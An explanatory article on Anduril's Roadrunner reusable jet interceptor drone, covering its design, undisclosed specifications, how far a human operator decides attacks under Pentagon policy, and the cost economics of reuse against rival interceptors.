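# Anduril Roadrunner: the reusable jet interceptor drone

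## What is Roadrunner, and why was it built?

Roadrunner is a small, uncrewed jet aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Anduril Industries, a defence company in Costa Mesa, California, unveiled it on 1 December 2023 along with an armed version, Roadrunner-M (M for munition). Roadrunner-M carries an explosive warhead to a hostile drone or cruise missile and detonates beside it, destroying itself as well. If its operator decides against an attack, it flies back, lands on its tail and can fly again after refuelling. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, described it to reporters as "somewhere between a reusable missile" and a full-scale autonomous aircraft, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

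In air defence, an interceptor is a missile or drone that destroys a flying target. Until recently, nearly all interceptors were missiles, which don't return after launch. Anduril wanted to recover interceptors that were launched but not used, because the targets air defences face had changed. Most of Roadrunner's unusual features follow from that aim.

### The gap in air defence

The US military sorts drones into five groups, mainly by weight, with small quadcopters in the lowest. Group 3 includes drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg). Its best-known member is the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies to its target and explodes on it. Russia has launched dozens of them at Ukrainian cities in single attacks. FlightGlobal reported that Ukraine shot down at least 40 during a raid on Kyiv on 25 November 2023, a few days before Anduril announced Roadrunner. A cruise missile also has wings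 and an engine and flies through the atmosphere all the way to its target, usually much faster. The Los Angeles Times' *This new AI-powered drone is both a bomb and a boomerang* reports that Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, argued at the unveiling that the two were blurring into one class of weapon, which an attacker can launch in large numbers for tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

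A common defence against a small drone is a jammer, which drowns out the radio link between drone and pilot. It does little to a drone that follows a stored route, because there is no link to break. In a press call covered in The War Zone's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover*, Brose gave this as one reason for building Roadrunner. He also thought that lasers and other directed-energy weapons needed a lot more work. He had a rival product to sell, but The War Zone also noted that a laser can engage only one target at a time and that weather and smoke weaken it. Small interceptor drones were not enough either. Anduril already made the Anvil, a quadcopter that rams its target. Demarest (2023), in *Anduril unveils Anvil-M counter-drone kit that can defeat smaller UAS*, reported on a version with a warhead two months before Roadrunner appeared, but both versions were for drones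 in Groups 1 and 2.

Guided missiles such as the American Patriot, at the other end, can bring down a Shahed or a cruise missile, but they are slow to make and each Patriot costs millions of dollars. In Defense One's *Anduril unveils jet-powered interceptor designed to down enemy drones, missiles*, Brose complained as much about coverage as about cost, because too many sites are now within reach of an attack to put a Patriot battery at each one. According to Luckey, buyers of Anduril's Sentry towers, which are masts with sensors that detect and track aircraft, said that they liked seeing drones but needed some way to deal with them.

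A recent attack looks much like the problem Brose described. On 3 June 2026, Iran struck Kuwait's airport with missiles and drones, killing one person. In Breaking Defense's *US approves $2B sale of Anduril counter-drone systems to Kuwait* (2026), Zafer Al Ajami, a retired Kuwaiti air force colonel, said that cheap Shaheds had overwhelmed the Patriot batteries. This is one officer's interpretation of a mixed attack, given soon afterward. The proposed sale includes Roadrunner-M.

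Besides cost and numbers, defenders face the problem of identifying targets. They usually start with a cue from an outside sensor, which reports an object's position and course. The object may be a drone, or the cue may be a false alarm. A missile battery's crew has to be sure before firing, and the target gets closer while they decide. Anduril designed Roadrunner-M to launch on the cue, so that the operator can decide later whether to attack. It can loiter, or stay in the air, near the possible target while its sensors give the operator a better look. Brose called this "launch without regret". Air forces do something similar when they scramble fighters to inspect an unknown aircraft, but fighters need an airfield.

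Brose was "pretty sure" that Anduril had built the first recoverable weapon, but parts of the idea are older. Iran has a loitering anti-aircraft missile called the 358, which the Houthi movement in Yemen claims to have used to shoot down Saudi and Emirati drones. It can't be recovered after launch. Anduril's ALTIUS, a tube-launched attack drone, can break off an attack and crash-land. Roadrunner is new in combining a jet fast enough to chase other aircraft with a landing gentle enough to leave it ready to fly again.

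### The aircraft and its nest

Roadrunner has delta (triangular) wings and stands upright on its tail. Its structure uses a lot of carbon fibre, according to Bloomberg, as cited by The War Zone. Published heights range from about five to six feet. Luckey would say only that it is shorter than he is, from which Defense Daily worked out a height of about five feet. FlightGlobal also gave roughly 1.5 m (5 ft), the Los Angeles Times gave 5½ feet, and Defense One and Overt Defense's *Anduril Industries Reveals Roadrunner VTOL Drone Family* (2023) gave six feet. Some of these figures are probably estimates by eye. Roadrunner is small enough for one person to move around.

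Two small turbojets power Roadrunner. A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it and gets its thrust from the exhaust. Roadrunner's engines can also deflect the exhaust to steer, which is called thrust vectoring. An aircraft that lands vertically needs this or a similar method because its wings and fins produce little force when hardly any air is flowing over them.

Anduril designed the engines itself and builds them in-house. Luckey said in FlightGlobal that the company had found no existing engine that met its needs on cost, size and capability. He told Defense Daily that making the engine gave Anduril control over performance and, more importantly, over cost. He also said that the engines go from cold to launch in seconds, which matters for an aircraft that has to catch something already in flight. He claimed that they produce more thrust for their volume than any other turbojet ever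 built, but outsiders cannot check this because Anduril has withheld the specifications and even the engine's name. Anduril planned to spread the expense over several products. The Los Angeles Times understood Luckey to mean that at least five were planned, starting with Roadrunner, while Defense One quoted him as if five were already using the engine.

Roadrunner lands tail first on legs that flip out from its base. The War Zone reports four legs, while Rosenberg reports three in *Anduril unveils Roadrunner VTOL and C-UAS*. Only Luckey's word supports the claims that a crew can refuel and relaunch the aircraft within a couple of minutes and that some airframes had already made dozens of flights when he spoke.

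The payload is modular, so a buyer can swap the warhead for something else. Roadrunner-M carries a camera and an explosive charge. A proximity fuse sets off the charge near the target, so the aircraft does not need a direct hit. Other versions can carry surveillance sensors or electronic warfare equipment. Luckey said Anduril also planned Roadrunners that would destroy a target and survive, and that he wanted other people to build payloads for the aircraft.

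Each Roadrunner is stored in and launched from a box that Anduril calls a nest, which Defense One's reporter compared to an oversized refrigerator. The nest controls the temperature, monitors the aircraft's condition and runs periodic maintenance checks. Luckey claims it can do this for months at a time with nobody present, replacing a team of mechanics in a hangar. If that holds true in heat, dust and salt air, it may matter as much as anything about the aircraft itself, because a country could then spread nests over many sites and activate them remotely. Luckey talked of 100,000 Roadrunners around the world with very few people in charge of them. Up to four nests fit on a standard US military air cargo pallet, and The War Zone thought them small enough for trucks and boats.

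### Origin, name and unveiling

Development began with a napkin sketch a little under two years before the announcement. The Los Angeles Times reported that the original priorities were for the aircraft to take off from anywhere, sit for months and then launch on command, fly fast enough to catch its targets, and work with sensor systems to seek them out by itself. No military had asked for this, and Luckey thought a formal request for a recoverable missile "would have seemed like a joke" to the industry.

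Anduril emphasizes that it funded Roadrunner's development itself. That seems accurate for the first year but less so for the second, because public money arrived well before the public announcement. The Los Angeles Times found that US Special Operations Command paid Anduril $12.5 million for Roadrunner hardware in December 2022. The command's March 2023 budget documents included another $19.15 million to speed up development, testing and assessment.

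Anduril first called the project Rogue internally, but Luckey said the team decided the name didn't suit an AI-powered weapon. The final name is a joke at the expense of Raytheon (now RTX), which makes a jet-powered interceptor drone called Coyote that the US Army already uses. In the Warner Bros. cartoons, the coyote never catches the roadrunner.

Brose and Luckey, who had sold his virtual reality company Oculus VR to Facebook, briefed reporters by video on 29 November 2023 and showed the aircraft at the Costa Mesa headquarters the next day. By then Anduril had flown a demonstration in Nevada and had one US customer, which it would not name.

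They also disclosed a firefighting version. It was competing in XPRIZE Wildfire, an $11 million contest for systems that detect destructive wildfires early or put them out. Luckey would not explain how the system worked because the contest was still running. The Orange County Business Journal's *Anduril's Roadrunner Aims to Revolutionize Warfare* mentioned other civilian uses, including inspecting oil refineries and helping in search and rescue.

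Anduril seems to have dropped the firefighting Roadrunner before the XPRIZE final. XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* describes the company's entry in the final as Sentry towers, a different drone called Ghost-X, and Lattice, the Anduril software that combines sensor data and passes commands to machines. XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026), which covers the trials in Alaska that June, adds aircraft from other manufacturers and describes the Ghost-X drones dropping balls of fire retardant. Roadrunner appears in neither account, so the contest result is not evidence for or against it. Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* reports that Anduril's system missed its first two test fires and that the company eventually received $2.2 million in a contest nobody won outright.

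### What Anduril has not published

When Anduril unveiled Roadrunner, it declined to give the top speed, the range, or the size of the payload or warhead, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril develops new Roadrunner drones that it says can perform air defense* (2023). Anduril also has not disclosed the drone's altitude, endurance, or type of seeker, the sensor that guides a weapon in the last part of its flight. Roadrunner-M carries a camera, but Anduril has not explained what guides it.

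The other descriptions of Roadrunner's performance are mostly adjectives. "High subsonic" speed means somewhat below the speed of sound, which is about 1,225 km/h at sea level. Luckey admitted that Roadrunner "doesn't have the legs" to join the drones that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. Those drones need roughly a fighter's range, so his remark shows only that Roadrunner's range is shorter than that. He put the Shahed at the low end of what Roadrunner could usefully attack and full-size aircraft at the top. The Special Operations Command programme covered only Group 3 drones, and the company's own video shows a hit on a Group 3 target, so the only support for including full-size aircraft is Luckey's claim.

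Almost no new specifications for Roadrunner have become public in three years. *Anduril Roadrunner* (Parsch, 2025), an entry in an independent directory of US missiles, gives a length of about 1.5 m and notes that no performance data are public. *US approves Anduril C-UAS sale to Kuwait* (Binnie, 2026) gives only "a high subsonic speed". Anduril has disclosed more about its Barracuda missiles. When it presented them in September 2024, Janes reported that the smallest model had a 35 lb payload, a top speed of 500 knots and a range of 85 nautical miles when launched from the air. Anduril may be withholding Roadrunner's figures because it thinks an attacker could plan around an interceptor's exact reach, or because its first customer insisted.

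Anduril published ratios instead of figures. Its press release, which Manufacturing Business Technology ran as *Anduril Debuts Twin-Jet Autonomous Aircraft for Combatting Aerial Threats*, credits Roadrunner-M with three times the warhead payload, ten times the one-way effective range and three times the manoeuvrability in G force of "similar offerings on the market". Anduril did not name the offerings, as The War Zone pointed out at the time, so Roadrunner-M's actual range can't be worked out from the ratio. Coyote Block 2 is the obvious candidate, since it does a similar job and Luckey called it a competitor, but Anduril could have picked a different rival for each ratio, choosing whichever made the best contrast.

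Even with a named rival, the ratios would need careful interpretation. "Warhead payload" could mean the explosive alone or the whole warhead, and the damage also depends on how close to the target the fuse sets it off. One-way range is how far a Roadrunner-M can fly without returning. To return for reuse, it must turn back before half its fuel is gone, keeping some for loitering and for a vertical landing, when its engines rather than its wings hold it up. Its range on a return trip is therefore less than half the one-way figure, and a tenfold range advantage over an expendable rival shrinks to less than fivefold.

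G force measures how hard an aircraft turns, in multiples of gravity. The radius of a turn is the square of the speed divided by the sideways acceleration (r = v²/a), so doubling the speed quadruples the radius at the same G. If Roadrunner-M pulls three times the G of a slower interceptor but flies 1.7 times as fast, the two turn in circles of nearly the same size.

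## How does it intercept a target, and what does a person decide?

### The demonstration at Jackass Flats

In November 2023 Bloomberg watched a Roadrunner-M chase a target drone at Jackass Flats, a desert basin in Nevada. Its account, which The War Zone summarized, is probably the most detailed public description of an interception. The nearby Nevada National Security Site, which is government-run, has separately announced an agreement to host Anduril's tests.

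One of Anduril's Sentry towers detected the drone, tracked it, and fed its speed and trajectory into Lattice. The operator, an Anduril test pilot, received imagery of the drone, manually marked it as hostile, and launched the Roadrunner-M. The aircraft took off toward the target and began sending sensor data and pictures to Lattice. The test pilot then gave a second order, to engage, and the display indicated a successful intercept.

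Anduril wanted to show the vertical landing on the same flight, so the Roadrunner-M did not explode. Instead, a proximity sensor on the aircraft registered the intercept, and the aircraft flew home. The flight is decent evidence that the guidance brought it close to the target, but it provides no evidence about the warhead.

The only public evidence of live intercepts is Anduril's own statements and video. According to Defense Daily, the video shows a Roadrunner-M destroying a jet-powered Group 3 target, and Luckey said that the aircraft had made many live-fire flights. The Los Angeles Times described the target as a "Reaper-style drone", which would put it two groups higher. Spoils of War's *Drone Test* urges careful scrutiny of the company's demonstrations, including Roadrunner's. It cites a test in which the US Army filled a Bradley fighting vehicle's ammunition compartments with water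 so that the vehicle would not blow up.

In Nevada, the test pilot labelled the drone hostile before launch, using pictures that were already available. Under Anduril's "launch without regret" approach, that judgment comes after launch. The operator might send several Roadrunner-Ms on a doubtful cue, let them loiter, then order one to attack and recall the rest. Brose said Anduril recalled aircraft in all its daily testing. But Bloomberg's demonstration did not include the hard task of judging an unknown object from the camera of a fast jet.

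### What Anduril means by "autonomous"

Anduril calls Roadrunner an autonomous air vehicle. "Autonomous" covers flying and landing, finding and tracking a target, and deciding to attack it, and the evidence for autonomy differs for each.

Roadrunner flies and lands without a pilot steering it. Bloomberg saw this happen, and few people object to it.

It is less clear how well Roadrunner can find and track a target on its own. Luckey said that its onboard sensors and processing let it find a target, work out the best path to it and destroy it, though it can also take a cue from almost any radar. In the Nevada demonstration, a Roadrunner-M closed on a drone that a tower had already located, so the test did not show whether it can search the sky alone. Guided missiles have been able to close on targets located by other sensors for decades.

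In Nevada, the test pilot made the decision to attack. Brose presented this as a principle in a statement to Wired, calling for "human agency for identifying and classifying a threat" and "human accountability for any action that gets taken against that threat". Niles, who quotes the statement in *Drone Hunting Jet Drone Unveiled*, took it to mean that a person decides whether to attack. But a person can be accountable for an attack without approving it, as a ship's captain is for an automatic gun that picks its own targets.

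Luckey's account and Brose's are compatible if the software finds objects and a person decides what they are. Anduril's launch statement, which Manufacturing Business Technology reprinted, blurs that division by saying that Roadrunner-M can "rapidly identify, intercept and destroy" threats. In Brose's later description of Lattice, the software does much of the identifying and a person supplies the intent. Interviewed for the New York Times by Douthat (2026), in *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, he said that the software has to tell a bird from a drone and a civilian aeroplane from a military one. It can then assign a weapon to the target, "if that's the intent of the human operator".

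Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, classifies them by whether an operator selects the targets. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action (DefenseScoop, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under these definitions, the Roadrunner-M in Nevada was semi-autonomous.

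This may change. In DefenseScoop's *Anduril develops new Roadrunner drones*, Brose said that countering large attacks meant moving more autonomy onto the aircraft, and that Anduril was at "the very beginning of that journey". He mentioned Roadrunners working together, but did not say whether they would choose targets.

Other companies use the same terms to mean different things. *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors* (Terrill, 2026) describes three products from one American start-up. A pilot flies the Guardian 1 by hand. The Guardian 2 launches toward a drone that a radar has detected, but a person still steers the final approach. After a radar cue, the Guardian 3 detects and strikes the target by itself. Roadrunner-M requires less piloting than the Guardian 2, but in Nevada it still needed an order to attack.

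### How much time the operator has

An early launch gives the operator more time to decide. In a simple model, a sensor detects a target at distance D from the defended site, and the defender must hit it no closer than distance d. The target flies at speed v and the interceptor at speed u. An operator who decides before launching has (D − d)/v − d/u to do so. If the interceptor is already waiting at distance d, the operator has (D − d)/v, which is longer by the interceptor's flight time, d/u.

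Anduril has not published the figures needed to calculate how much decision time Roadrunner gains by launching early, so this example uses round numbers. It assumes detection at 20 km, interception no closer than 5 km and an interceptor speed of 250 metres per second. Launching early then adds 20 seconds. Against a cruise missile flying at the same speed, the time to decide rises from 40 seconds to 60, which is a real improvement. Against a Shahed flying at 50 metres per second, it rises from 280 seconds to 300, which hardly matters, so the benefit of loitering against slow drones is a closer look at the target.

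A swarm leaves the operator less time for each target. Anduril designed Roadrunner so that one person could launch, manage and recover several at once, though coverage of its unveiling gives no maximum. If 40 Shaheds arrive together and the operator has five minutes, that leaves 7.5 seconds to label each drone and order the attack. With 40 cruise missiles and one minute, the operator has 1.5 seconds for each, which is too short to study a picture.

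In practice the operator would probably approve groups of targets, such as everything on a certain course at a certain speed. Under Directive 3000.09, this would still be semi-autonomous if the operator had selected the specific group. But the operator would be approving a rule that software then applies to each object. This works well if the group contains only Shaheds, but a friendly drone flying home among them could be attacked too.

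Douthat asked Brose whether a human in such a system might become a rubber stamp. Brose said it depends on context, and pointed to areas of active hostilities, where a military warns ships and aircraft to stay away and then delegates more to machines. That answer is reasonable for open sea but less reassuring at Kuwait's airport, where the defenders have to protect airspace that airliners also use.

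### The OpenAI partnership

On 4 December 2024, Anduril announced a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Quartz, the partnership's aims included condensing urgent data and helping to "reduce the burden on human operators". Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that the companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations. The announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), proposed combining the models with Lattice to detect, assess and respond to aerial threats.

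Such a model could save an operator several of those 7.5 seconds. It would also leave the operator judging a summary, with less reason or opportunity to check the picture behind it.

Two years later, there is no public sign that the partnership has produced a fielded system, for Roadrunner or anything else. Brose told Douthat in May 2026 that Anduril had partnerships with the large AI companies and that they were eager for its military data, but he described no product. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined a Pentagon drone-swarm competition with two defence companies. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would have no part in targeting.

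OpenAI and Anduril also seem to disagree about how far a supplier should limit its customer. Fortune (2026) reported on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, another AI company, which had refused to lift safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the Pentagon would accept essentially the same limits on OpenAI's technology. Brose thinks suppliers should have no such veto, and that a company should decline the work if it cannot trust the government to follow the law.

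### The dispute over automatic air defence

The usual argument for automation is speed. Brose told Douthat that an air defence has to identify a threat and assign a weapon within seconds, faster than people can manage. Navies accepted this long ago, and the US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, since 1980. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires by itself. Leaving it off is also risky. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors aboard the frigate USS Stark, whose crew had left its Phalanx on standby.

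Phalanx is a weaker precedent for Roadrunner than it looks. The gun reaches about a mile, and very little except an attacker flies straight at a warship at missile speed inside that distance. Even so, in 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a target for gunnery practice. A Roadrunner-M flies farther out and loiters where other aircraft may be, so its targeting rules would have to exclude many more harmless objects.

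Staffing is another argument for automation. Powerus's president, Brett Velicovich, told Terrill that most Ukrainian interceptors are manually controlled, and that this works because Ukraine has whole brigades of experienced drone pilots. Other countries don't have them. Velicovich sells an alternative to manual control, but his point is plausible. However, it supports automatic steering, which Roadrunner already has, much more than automatic decisions, because approving a target takes different skills from steering an interceptor into it.

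If an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can neither approve an attack nor call it off. The interceptor then has to carry out its last order, return, or choose its next action without a person. Anduril has not explained publicly which of these Roadrunner-M does. Returning is safe for bystanders, but it gives the attacker an easy way to defeat the defence. Brose wants a pilot flying near robotic fighter jets, partly because jamming can block control from a distance. A similar compromise for Roadrunner might be a short, well-protected link and an attack order that expires.

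Supporters also point out that a drone has nobody aboard. Brose would set a much higher bar for a machine that hunts people than for one that protects them from incoming missiles. This is probably the best argument for automatic air defence, but it assumes that the target is a drone. Luckey advertises Roadrunner as able to destroy full-size aircraft, which usually have crews.

Air-defense crews can mistakenly shoot down friendly aircraft, as American Patriot missile crews did early in the Iraq war. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

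The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the war's first month, while Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. Software that mislabelled one in 10,000 of those flights would produce about four false targets. Any air defence has the same problem when friendly flights are common and attacks are rare, however good its sensors.

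Roadrunner-M partly addresses this problem. The Patriot crew had to judge from a radar track. A camera close to the Tornado might have shown them that it was a crewed jet, and they could also have called a Roadrunner-M back. But cloud can hide a target from a camera, and a crew with a minute to decide has little time to send a Roadrunner-M to look.

A better picture also doesn't help an operator who has stopped looking. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. Deferring to a machine that is nearly always right is sensible most of the time, so the habit is hard to train away. "Launch without regret" might strengthen it. If crews launch at every cue, an armed interceptor will often be beside the object before anyone has thought hard about it, and attacking will be the easy next step. Anduril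 would reply that being able to recall the interceptor makes it easy to decide against attacking. Only exercises with realistic false alarms could show which effect is stronger.

Another worry is that Roadrunner may not be used only for defense. Luckey told DefenseScoop that different payloads could let it go after targets on land and at sea, and The War Zone suggested that a version with a warhead could dive onto ground targets. The same is true of many missiles, and it's hardly a reason to leave a city undefended. But it does mean that permission for Roadrunner to fire automatically at incoming drones should not extend to its other uses.

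Most published critics discuss weapons like Roadrunner rather than Roadrunner itself. Spoils of War names it, but questions the company's videos, not the drone's autonomy. The Columbus Free Press complains that neither Anduril nor the US Army has explained how Anduril's Lattice software meets the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) reports that the Army chose Lattice for counter-drone fire control in October 2025. The complaint applies indirectly to Roadrunner because Lattice can command it.

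Mind Matters' *Autonomous AI War Technology Delivers Killer Robots* (2025) responds to Luckey's views on AI weapons in general and warns that AI systems are built to carry out the mission whatever happens. Operators can recall Roadrunner-M, which addresses this concern fairly directly as long as the communications link works.

### The rules

No US rule requires a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons and has never contained the phrase "human in the loop." The directive requires a new autonomous weapon to pass a review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. Brose summarized the policy on lethal autonomous weapons to Douthat as "You're not not allowed to do that."

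The 2023 version of the directive includes an exemption that closely fits air defence. It waives the senior review for operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people. The weapons must be for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on a manned installation, vehicle or ship. A Roadrunner-M that chose its own targets while guarding a base could plausibly qualify. One loitering far away might not, but the directive sets no distance limit for "local" defence.

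The Pentagon declines to discuss which weapons have gone through the review, DefenseScoop reported in 2023, so outsiders cannot easily check how it applies the policy. That year's revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy as a whole "an inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks.

The directive may change soon or may have changed already. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). He wanted Directive 3000.09 updated by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

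The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define it in draft rules in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. Those records would help show whether an operator had 7.5 seconds or a minute. The draft would make the Pentagon's test office responsible for checking reliability, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

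The Pentagon is pressing officials to approve counter-drone weapons faster. In a September memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth targeted slow safety reviews, among other delays (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). In the November revision, he told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Neither memo, as reported, changes who may choose a target, but they make it more awkward for reviewers to ask for more testing.

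Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding international rules banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, with a person able to intervene in time. The ban on targeting people would not cover an interceptor that attacks only drones. The limits on duration and area could still affect Roadrunner-M if it ever chose its own targets, because loitering increases both the time and the area in which it could attack.

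UN talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a text. By the end of 2025 it had a draft but no agreement, and its mandate ran until the treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. In the UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, 156 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025. The United States and Russia voted against it.

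## Does reuse make it cheaper?

Roadrunner-M comes back only if it has not detonated, so each successful interception uses one up, as with a missile. Reuse saves only the interceptors that a crew launches and then doesn't need.

The Los Angeles Times introduced Roadrunner as a missile that could fly home and try again if it missed. Brose described a different case to Defense Daily, in which a crew recalls the spare interceptors it did not need. The argument for "launch without regret" is therefore that crews can recover interceptors launched on false alarms or as spares, and it depends on a quick turnaround. Luckey said Roadrunner needs a couple of minutes between flights, while SpaceX's rockets typically need weeks or months of work.

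Versions that carry sensors or jammers can return from every flight. Luckey also promised a version that would survive destroying its target. That would change the economics completely, but three years later Anduril has not shown one in public. Its newest interceptor, Steelfin, is a missile, reported in October in Newdick's *Anduril Unveils Steelfin Family Of Modular Surface-To-Air Missiles* (2026). Globes' *Israel in talks to buy drone interceptors from Anduril* (2026) describes it as a two-stage design that kills by direct hit or with fragments, so it can't be reused.

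Raytheon may be closer to an interceptor that can be reused after it takes down a drone. Army Recognition mentions a recoverable Coyote, the Block 3NK, which disables drones without an explosive warhead. But HigherGov, a site that summarizes US budget documents, says the non-explosive Coyote is for drones in Groups 1 and 2, which are smaller than a Shahed.

### What one costs

Anduril doesn't publish a price. At the unveiling, Brose said "low six figures" and Luckey said "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". Luckey told the Orange County Business Journal that he had "a clear path to make it a lot cheaper than that", and told The War Zone that Roadrunner's expensive parts get cheaper in quantity. No published figure shows whether the price has fallen.

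The best outside check on the price is a 2024 Pentagon contract. *Anduril Awarded $250 Million Air Defense Production Contract* gives its value as $249,978,466, for more than 500 Roadrunner-Ms and an unstated number of Pulsar jammers. Dividing the full amount among the Roadrunner-Ms alone gives less than $500,000 each. The true price must be lower because the total includes the jammers, but we can't tell by how much without knowing their price.

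Budget documents from 2025 and 2026 don't seem to settle the question. HigherGov's summary of the Army's 2026 counter-drone research budget mentions Roadrunner only as a weapon to connect to the Army's command software. The Special Operations Command budget line that covers counter-drone equipment, *Warrior Systems <$5M*, also covers rifles, radios and medical kits, and its summary gives no Roadrunner price. The $1.98 billion package for Kuwait doesn't show Roadrunner-M's price either, because, according to Binnie, it also includes jammers, towers, software and a second interceptor.

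Other published estimates conflict. Globes infers a price of about $1.8 million from company statements that Roadrunner-M costs a third as much as a Patriot missile. At that price, 500 would cost $900 million, more than three times the value of the 2024 contract, so the inference is almost certainly wrong. Globes also cites a Business Insider estimate of $125,000 to $500,000, which fits the contract. According to Sandboxx, Anduril has acknowledged that Roadrunner costs more than most traditional interceptors. It costs more than Coyote but less than Patriot or the larger naval missiles.

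The calculations below use $250,000, which is a guess in the middle of the plausible range.

### When reuse pays

Let c be the price of a Roadrunner-M and p the share of launches that end in detonation. Of the aircraft that don't detonate, a share l crash or go missing, and each one costs r to service. The expected cost per launch is then

pc + (1 − p)(lc + r)

The first part is the cost of the aircraft that explode. The second is the cost of bringing the others home.

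In the most favourable case for Anduril, no returning aircraft are lost and servicing is free. The average cost per launch is then the aircraft's price multiplied by the share of launches that end in detonation. At $250,000, Roadrunner-M is cheaper per launch than a $100,000 single-use interceptor if fewer than 40% of launches end in detonation, and cheaper than a $15,000 one if fewer than 6% do. If instead 5% of returning aircraft are lost and servicing costs $5,000, bringing an aircraft home costs $17,500 on average. The first threshold then drops to about 35%, and Roadrunner-M is never cheaper than the $15,000 interceptor, because recovery alone costs more than that.

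These inputs are illustrative because Anduril has published neither its loss rate nor its servicing cost. Luckey's remark that some airframes had made "dozens of flights" is not enough to estimate the loss rate. At a 5% loss rate per flight, about 29% of airframes would survive 24 flights, and a founder would mention the survivors.

The price matters even more:

| Price of a Roadrunner-M | Beats a $100,000 rival if detonations are below (no losses or servicing) | The same, with 5% losses and $5,000 servicing | Beats a $15,000 rival if detonations are below (no losses or servicing) |
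|---|---|---|---|
| $125,000 | 80% | 78% | 12% |
| $250,000 | 40% | 35% | 6% |
| $500,000 | 20% | 15% | 3% |

Reuse saves the most money on patrols and false alarms. Suppose a base launches at ten doubtful radar contacts and only one is hostile. With the same losses and servicing costs, ten Roadrunner-M launches cost about $410,000 on average, against $1 million for ten $100,000 interceptors. Training is similar because almost every aircraft should come back.

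This comparison assumes that a crew with single-use interceptors would launch just as freely, but it probably wouldn't. If it waited until it was sure, it would fire one interceptor and spend $100,000. Compared with that crew, a crew with Roadrunner gets extra time and a closer look, and the base pays about $310,000 for them.

In a mass attack, nearly every launch ends in detonation, so few aircraft can be reused. Stopping 40 Shaheds with one interceptor each would take $10 million worth of Roadrunner-Ms, $4 million worth of $100,000 interceptors or $600,000 worth of $15,000 drones, if all of them hit. Decoys would make Roadrunner more competitive, because a crew could recall an aircraft that found one. But even if 40% of the attackers were decoys and the operator spotted every one, 60% of launches would still end in detonation, well above the maximum rate at which Roadrunner would be cheaper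 than the $100,000 interceptor.

Brose's case of sending spares falls in between. Suppose a crew sends two interceptors at each target, and the first succeeds 80% of the time. If they are Roadrunner-Ms, the second usually returns, and the pair costs about $314,000 on average. Two $100,000 interceptors fired together cost $200,000. Two Stingers cost about $800,000, based on The War Zone's figure of roughly $400,000 each. Reuse can't make Roadrunner cheaper to use than an interceptor at less than half its price, but it does increase the savings over an expensive one.

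### The rivals

Coyote Block 2 is the nearest equivalent to Roadrunner, and it can also loiter. Roaten reported in *US Army details acquisition plans for Coyote C-UAS capability* that Coyote had been destroying Group 3 drones in the Middle East for some time and that the Army planned to order 6,000 by 2029.

The Coyote's price seems to have gone up. *Coyote, Roadrunner Loitering Drone Interceptors To Arm U.S. Navy Destroyers*, from TWZ (formerly The War Zone), put it at about $100,000 in 2025. The order reported in Defense Daily's *Army Awards RTX $75 Million Rapid Acquisition Deal For 600 Coyote Interceptors* works out at $125,000 each. According to GovConWire, the Army has requested $111 million to buy 800 in fiscal 2027, or about $139,000 each. At that price, the threshold for a $250,000 Roadrunner-M rises from 35% to 52%.

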